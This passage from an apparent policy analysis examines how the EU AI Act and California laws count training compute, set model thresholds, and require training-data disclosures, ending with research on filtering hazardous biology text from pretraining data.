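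The short architecture formula can greatly overstate the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model were a mixture-of-experts model that used 20 billion parameters per token. The formula would still give 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP if it counted all 200 billion parameters, but the chips would have performed only about 2.04 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues say to count only active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but restricts the short formula to dense models, which use every parameter for each token. Its general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each and is correct for both kinds of model.

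The formula also leaves out compute used to generate training data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Language models that learn from their own attempts at problems also use compute to generate those attempts, though the proportions differ. A developer that counts only the tokens used to update the model could miss much of this compute.

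Long texts cause a smaller error, because the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5% of its training on very long texts, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The Commission tries to exclude cases where the formula is inaccurate by requiring that the number of parameters be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This excludes almost nothing, because a twelfth of a 131,000-token input is only about 11,000, and commercial language models have billions of parameters. The Commission seems to have misstated the condition, since the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that its guidelines cite for the formula compares the input length with the width of the model's layers.

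### What goes into the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. A model that exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the Commission uses the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

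The effect of the rules is clearest for a model near the threshold. For example, a developer might train a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The developer also owns a larger "parent" model with 400 billion parameters and uses it for distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the larger one's output. The parent generates 2.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The developer keeps the best tenth for training and does not publish it.

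| Computation | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Counts? | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 13 trillion tokens | 7.8 | Yes | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.3 | Yes | 8.1 |
| Generating the synthetic text it keeps | 0.2 | Yes | 8.3 |
| Generating the synthetic text it discards | 1.8 | Yes | 10.1 |
| Training the parent model | 50 | No | 10.1 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | No | 10.1 |
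| Training a reward model, which scores answers during fine-tuning | 0.2 | No | 10.1 |
| Evaluations and attacks by testers | 0.1 | No | 10.1 |

This model exceeds the threshold only because the compute used to generate discarded text is included. The Commission counts this compute because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones. If the developer published the synthetic text, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 8.1 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. A company could use the exception to stay below the threshold, though few would give rivals their best training data just for that.

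Excluding the parent's training lowers the total the most. With every row included, the total would be 6.3 × 10^25, more than six times the official figure. There are practical reasons to leave the parent out, since its compute may be another company's secret and one large parent can have dozens of small descendants. If the parent is on the EU market, its developer must account for it separately. The rules are less clear for a parent that the company never releases. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, but they don't specify whether producing training data for another model qualifies.

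A developer can leave failed experiments out of the total only if their sole contribution was what the staff learned from them. If the final run starts from an experiment's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts. Compute is also added when models are merged. If two models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and shared no training, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

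Fine-tuning by the original developer adds to the model's compute total. The Commission treats everything a developer does from the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model, even after release. A model can therefore cross 10^25 FLOP while customers are already using it.

Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the 2.04 × 10^25 example. If the original was a systemic-risk model, so is the modified one. If it was an ordinary model, the duties on documentation and data cover only the modification.

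The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues put one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pretraining compute. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, went to everything after pretraining. If DeepSeek's pretrained model is treated as the original, that is a quarter of the original compute, still below a third. The rule is simple to apply, but it will miss modifications that use little compute and still change what a model can do.

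A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the developer of the example model kept its compute secret, a customer who modified the model and couldn't estimate the figure would become responsible at about half the usual amount.

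The rules also seem to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the original model is below it and the addition is only 31% of the original compute, just short of the one-third test. On a plain reading, neither the developer nor the company has to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold the company responsible if its modification changed the model significantly.

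It may be unclear who modified a closed model. A customer can choose the training examples and start the fine-tuning through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer modified the model.

### The 30% margin

Developers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 may have used as little as 9.8 × 10^24. If the reported figure is between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, a regulator cannot tell from it alone which side of the 10^25 threshold the model is on.

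The developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on its estimate. A developer whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 must keep monitoring its compute but need not notify the Commission yet. The margin does not allow a developer that believes the total is 1.04 × 10^25 to report 8 × 10^24, though it would make deliberate underreporting hard to prove.

A notification must give the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe the method and any approximations. Two significant figures suggest more precision than a 30% margin supports, so the description is at least as useful to the AI Office as the number. More developers will soon have to make these estimates. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

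The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the 30% margin, so the choice of method can decide a model's class. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and use an average. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose between them. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

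### Disputed choices

Erben and colleagues disagree most sharply with the Commission over synthetic data. They would exclude the compute used to generate any text that other models could also learn from, public or not. They argue that such text resembles an ordinary data set, and that a company that makes its own should not be worse off than one that buys it. The example model's total would then be 8.1 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply. Their fairness argument is good, but Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as they acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have left it out altogether.

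The Commission and Erben and colleagues also disagree about how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP and share no earlier training, the total appears to be 10^26 under the Commission's rule on reused weights. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because the models' abilities do not add up when they are combined. They concede that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach is harder to exploit, though it may overstate what such a model can do.

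Smaller differences concern auxiliary models and minor operations. The Commission excludes the training of all auxiliary models, whereas Erben and colleagues would count an auxiliary model's training when it and the main model train against each other and improve together. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The Commission has no such exemption, although its error margin may have a similar effect.

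For networks with one-bit weights, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the short formula could fall to 0.16. They derived this figure from energy savings, but using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. A developer that used 0.16 would probably report far less compute than the Commission's rules require.

California's SB 53 leaves most of these questions open. Its threshold is 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition has no specific provisions for synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments, and no margin of error. A developer could plausibly report a lower total for the same model in California than in the EU by leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic text. SB 53 also has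 no one-third rule, which makes it less clear when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for the result.

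## What a compute figure says about a model

The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities. This presumption is based on the observation that neural networks trained with more compute make better predictions on average. The pattern holds very reliably for average prediction error, less reliably for test scores, and poorly for any single ability that a regulator might worry about.

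### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

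L = 1.69 + 406 / P^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training compute is about 6 × P × D, so a developer with more compute can shrink both terms.

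The 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP model from the previous section, with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, would have a loss of 1.83. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss would fall to 1.79. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token would rise from 16.0% to 16.7%. These are extrapolations because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models, and the constants depend on the data.

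A model's loss also depends on how the developer divides compute between model size and training data. If the same 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP were used to train a model ten times larger on a tenth of the data, the loss would be 1.87. This worse split would raise the loss by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would lower it. A compute total alone does not show which split the developer chose.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A model could become far better at virology with almost no change in its loss, because virology makes up a tiny part of that text.

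Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a calculation takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get the whole calculation right only 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed 60% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. Forecasters can use this to predict the jump if they know which steps matter and can measure them in smaller models. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model can complete a cyberattack still faces a jump, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails.

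### From compute to test scores

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, has measured how closely benchmark scores follow training compute. It took language models with known training compute, held out some of them in turn, and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

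The scatter among all models is probably wider than among those Epoch AI used to fit its curves. Epoch AI included only models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it left out reasoning models because their scores may follow a different pattern. Regulators can expect a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP, but they can't use compute to tell which of two models near a threshold is more capable.

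Erben and colleagues conclude that compute gives some indication of a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. Their example is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, which took about 2% of its original training compute. Small models like this one seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones across subjects, but they can still be good at the one narrow skill that concerns a regulator.

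### The case for a threshold

Regulators use compute despite these weaknesses because they can get the figure before the model is trained. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will exceed a threshold, since such an expensive run is planned in advance. They recommend a first notification even earlier, when the developer decides how much compute to allocate. Capability tests can't give a warning at that stage because there is no model to test yet.

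Anyone with the inputs can also calculate the figure, though the result depends somewhat on the method. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that compute is essential for training, so a developer can't do without it the way it might drop a feature that triggers a legal duty.

A compute figure also indicates roughly how much a model cost to train. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training at 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of dollars. A threshold at that level leaves out most universities and small companies without needing a special exemption for them, and the companies it covers can afford to run evaluations.

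Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler for the view that compute works as an initial filter to pick out potentially risky models for further scrutiny. Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works is less independent than it looks. Still, Heim and Koessler's main argument is that compute, though an imperfect indicator of capability, is better than anything else available before deployment.

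### Better algorithms

Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones.

Developers keep getting more from each operation through cleaner data, better network designs and better training methods. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improved algorithms contribute as much as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace has held since EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, developers have gained a factor of 16 in three years. A model trained today with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP would then match one trained in December 2023 with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. However, the nine-month figure comes from older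 studies, and Erben and colleagues warn that measuring the effect at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capability. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as still near the state of the art in August 2025. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scores 150.0. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as the smaller model and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

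Prices offer indirect evidence from 2026. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast. Smaller models with the same abilities are presumably part of the cause, but chips have also become cheaper, so the fall in cost doesn't measure a fall in training compute.

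Defenders of thresholds reply that companies use efficiency gains to train bigger models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, whereas algorithmic efficiency that doubles every nine months grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The newest and most capable models therefore still tend to be the ones trained with the most compute. This supports using a threshold to find the frontier, but not to find every model that can do some particular dangerous thing, because models trained with less and less compute become able to do it.

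### Distillation

Distillation can also give a model trained with little compute abilities that a larger model needed far more compute to develop. The school mathematics result above shows that adding a skill can take very little compute when someone supplies good synthetic examples. Nobody seems to have a general figure for how much training compute distillation saves, and the saving would differ greatly between a broad assistant and a model trained for one skill. The EU's counting rules do not correct for this, since they leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

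The usual reply is that someone has to train the larger model first. If that model exceeds the threshold, the regulator learns about its abilities before they spread to models trained with less compute, and others have some time to prepare defences. Erben and colleagues advise against lowering thresholds as abilities spread to such models, because a lower threshold would also cover many old and harmless models. They would use other legal tools for the low-compute models that gain these abilities, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

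The reply works only if the regulator knows about the larger model. If a developer keeps that model in-house and sells only models distilled from it, the EU's rules may not cover the larger model, and a regulator that received only the small model's compute figure would have no warning.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws on advanced AI assumed larger pretraining runs would keep producing more capable models, and that this assumption was already failing. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Good text was also running short. One estimate put the world's total at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Companies were turning to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and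 to inference-time reasoning, in which the model spends more computation on each answer.

Reinforcement learning is the smaller problem for a compute threshold, because it is part of training. The Commission's guidelines, which came after Caputo's essay, include it in the cumulative total. But it can add more ability per operation than pretraining. Erben and colleagues judge that the 20% of DeepSeek R1's compute that came after pretraining improved its reasoning disproportionately. If the pretrained model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, R1's total was about 3.75 × 10^24, still far below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues caution that R1 is a single case, since other developers of reasoning models have not published how they divide their compute.

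The training compute total excludes inference-time reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American threshold of 10^26 FLOP accounts for it. The paper suggests that an ability which requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The paper offers this hundredfold reduction as an illustration, not a measurement. The user must also pay for the extra computation every time, which limits large-scale misuse, such as thousands of tailored frauds, far more than it limits someone who needs one answer to a hard problem.

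The public record can't settle whether pretraining has stopped growing, as Caputo feared. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. At a growth rate of five times a year, the largest run should have reached roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either companies have used their new chips for other things or they have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the totals. They do have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million in 2025.

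Erben and colleagues accept that a lasting shift to low-compute post-training of unchanged base models would make compute thresholds useless as an early warning. They saw no sign of such a shift in 2025. Later evidence looks less reassuring, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to computation at the time of use.

### A first filter

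Most defenders of thresholds therefore claim only that a threshold selects models for closer examination, and that the examination determines how dangerous they are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

On this view, a threshold can be useful even if many models above it turn out to be harmless and their developers have to run some unnecessary evaluations. Misses are more serious, because a model below the threshold may not be examined at all. R1 would have been such a miss in early 2025. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it must first notice it. Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the Act.

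Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine first, but they need other evidence to judge how risky a model is. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is not four times as risky as one trained with 10^25 FLOP, and it may be less capable than a newer model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but placed them above the threshold because of their abilities and their developers' resources. Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 soon became the third.

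Kumar and Manning forecast these numbers in April 2025. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divided that share among models of different sizes the way developers had from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method for models Epoch AI considers notable. The table gives medians, with ranges in brackets.

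| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count in mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | No comparable figure | About 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario of disappointing progress to one of an investment boom.

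The mid-2025 count of 33 fits the forecast well because it is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025. Any figure for December 2026 is a guess. Developers released about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024, and at that rate the total would now be around 70, close to the forecast of 77. There is too little evidence to make even that kind of check for 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found every count within their ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from those years, so the test is weaker than they suggest.

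### The EU's review

The growing numbers have put pressure on the Commission to change its threshold, which it can do by delegated act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the AI Act allows for updates but has no formula for making them. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, it had still not committed to an update, and *Beyond Training* listed the 10^25 threshold as in force in September.

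Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number the AI Office could examine properly. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports their recommendation, because the standard it sets changes as the most advanced models improve.

Raising the threshold to 10^26, though, would have excluded 31 of the 33 models with published estimates on Epoch AI's list, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. Whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained covered would have depended on figures that only their developers knew. The change would also relieve the AI Office only briefly if Kumar and Manning are right that about 24 models exceed 10^26 by now.

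Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the regulator's aim. A regulator that wants to study what is coming next should raise it as the frontier moves, while one that worries about a fixed level of ability should lower it as algorithms improve, unless society has learned to cope with that ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an extreme version of the second approach, prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. The Commission has to decide which aim it has before it can choose a threshold.

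One way to avoid repeated revisions is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues object that developers could not plan for such a threshold and might time their disclosures to influence it. Another problem is that Grok 4's record would set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a very large but unexceptional model would exempt competitors' more efficient ones from the stricter rules.

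### Other triggers

A law could instead classify models by capability tests, which measure what regulators want to know much more directly. But the tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. The scores are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's capability index, the uncertainty range is 144.6 to 150.0 for Grok 4 and 146.6 to 152.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so a legal cutoff at 148 would fall inside both ranges. Capability tests are therefore better for confirming or overturning a presumption about a model than for deciding which of many models to examine.

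Annex XIII already includes the number of users, which is easy to count but available only after release. It would also miss a dangerous model with only a hundred customers.

Revenue is even easier to establish, because large companies already have audited accounts. California combines revenue with compute and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies from those duties, including a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it earns much revenue.

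Regulators could also base a trigger on all the compute a company controls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 and that the company divided it roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training. Such a trigger would work the same way whether a developer used its chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning or long reasoning, and it would cover models the company never releases. It would miss a small firm with a distilled model. It suits duties that apply to the whole company, such as protecting weights and reporting incidents. To decide which of a company's models to test, a regulator still needs information about each one, and training compute is the earliest it can get.

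## What disclosure of training data reveals

Two models trained with the same compute can have very different training data. One may have learned from thousands of virology papers and the other from none. The EU and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data. So far, these descriptions give a regulator a rough idea of where the data came from but are little help in predicting what a model can do.

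### The EU's form

Every developer that has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a training-data summary, even if the model is open-source. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Both groups must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. In the first part, the developer identifies the model, describes the languages in the data, and places the amount of each type of data in one of three bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard, who compiles a data set of published summaries, compared 11 of them and found six in the top band, five in the middle one and none in the bottom one. xAI's Grok 4.5 was in the same band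 as an open model with only three billion parameters.

The second part covers the sources of the data, and the rules differ from source to source.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out or describe generally |
|---|---|---|
| Public data sets | Name of each "large" data set, with a link | Smaller data sets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for what types of content | Licensors and works |
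| Other private data sets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | All others |
| The developer's own web crawling | Crawler names, collection period, kinds of site, top 10% of domain names | Smaller domains, individual pages and works |
| Users | Whether it used their data, and which products supplied it | Amount and content |
| Synthetic data | Names of general-purpose models on the market that generated it | Other models that generated it |
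| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose | Names and amounts |

A developer has to name a public data set only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that used 12 trillion tokens of public text can therefore leave a collection of 350 billion tokens unnamed. No developer has to name more than 33 public data sets for any one type of content.

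A developer that does its own crawling lists the top 10% of domain names by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the rule's scope. The most natural reading is a tenth of all the domains, which would probably cover most of the text because large sites supply so much of it.

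The rule has a large gap. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public data set, so a developer that gets its web text there only has to name and link to the archive, not list the domains. A developer that collected the same pages itself might have to list thousands of websites.

In the third part, the developer explains how it respects website owners' objections to text and data mining and how it removes illegal content. Published virology is legal even when it is hazardous, so this part does not require the developer to disclose whether it filtered such text out.

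*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, criticises the form for its broad ranges. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of the training data. The AI Office will not check whether particular works were in that data, but it can check that the developer has filled in the form correctly, and fine the developer if it has not.

### California's law and the older datasheet

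California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text. Developers must post documentation on their websites that covers at least twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the data sets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
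- the types of data points
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed them
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

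California's law requires more disclosure about licensed data than the EU's, because developers must give the sources or owners of their data sets. It also covers more companies, because it has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Anyone who fine-tunes another company's model and materially changes its performance must publish documentation. But the law accepts a "high-level summary", sets no standard form and requires no list of websites. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. xAI has challenged the law in court.

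*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, was a forerunner of both laws. It proposed that whoever compiles a data set should write a document describing it, as manufacturers do for electronic components. The document would state the data set's purpose, contents, suitable uses and maintainer, and explain how the compilers collected and cleaned the data. It would also identify the groups of people in the data and any known errors. A compiler can provide this information much more easily than a developer who mixes hundreds of collections years later. The EU's form describes the mixture as a whole and omits most of this detail.

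### How much detail each use needs

Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. For training data, the minimal level covers little more than which topics and sources the developer included or excluded. The substantial level adds the proportion of dual-use material (text with both peaceful and harmful uses), an estimate of how much of this material got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and type of content. The comprehensive level includes a numerical breakdown of the data, the selection methods, and controlled querying, which lets an evaluator search the data without taking a copy.

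The EU's form doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It requires more about websites than the minimal level and less about hazardous topics.

| Use | Information needed | Level | What the EU's form provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A search for a work or website | Comprehensive | Large public data sets and crawled domains |
| Personal data | Sources of personal data; a search for a person | Comprehensive | Whether user data went into training |
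| Contamination of tests | A search for the test questions | Comprehensive | Date of the newest data |
| Hazardous knowledge | Topics removed and kept; the amount that got past filters | Minimal to substantial | No dedicated field |
| Languages and groups | Each one's share of the data | Comprehensive | Description in words |

A newspaper can look for its own site in a disclosed list of domains, but a novelist needs a search of the training data itself, because copies of a novel may be on many sites or in a scanned collection. The European Commission encourages, but does not require, developers to tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. Researchers can also test a model for signs that it was trained on a text, though the results are less certain than a search of the data.

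The form also shows whether a developer used data from its own products, which is useful to its customers who want to know whether a model learned from their personal data. But someone whose name appears on another person's blog can't tell from the form whether the model learned from that data.

A test is contaminated if its questions were in the training data, since the model may then answer from memory. A regulator can avoid this without searching the data by using questions written after the developer stopped collecting it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the latest collection date as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives it as July 2026, the month of release. Because collection ends so close to release, a regulator that wanted to be sure would have to write new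 questions for almost every model. California's law doesn't help much, because it counts testing and validation as training, so a developer could list a benchmark among its data sets without revealing whether the model learned from the questions or only answered them.

OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages in its training data. Anthropic names several languages, including Basque and Breton. A regulator in Malta could not tell from either summary how much Maltese text the model was trained on. The regulator would learn more by testing the model in Maltese, since models also apply some of what they learn in one language to others. The form covers the demographic make-up of the data only where that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give, and neither company provides it.

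### Filtering out hazardous text

Researchers get the best evidence on how data affect a model's abilities by removing a subject from the training data and then testing the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much text about potentially dangerous biology the researchers had removed.

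The filter worked in two stages. The researchers first used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A second, smaller model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then review the flagged documents and readmit the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this review and discarded everything flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. With the review, they removed only 5% from the final stage. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

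O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of these subjects, with no observed loss of general ability. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. A few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

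Filtering the training data gave limited protection because the filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if the model found it with a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such information.

These models were small. By the short compute formula, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better at larger scale. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text, token by token, from the training data of models of different sizes. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much compute as unfiltered ones to do equally well on medical text. Even those models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

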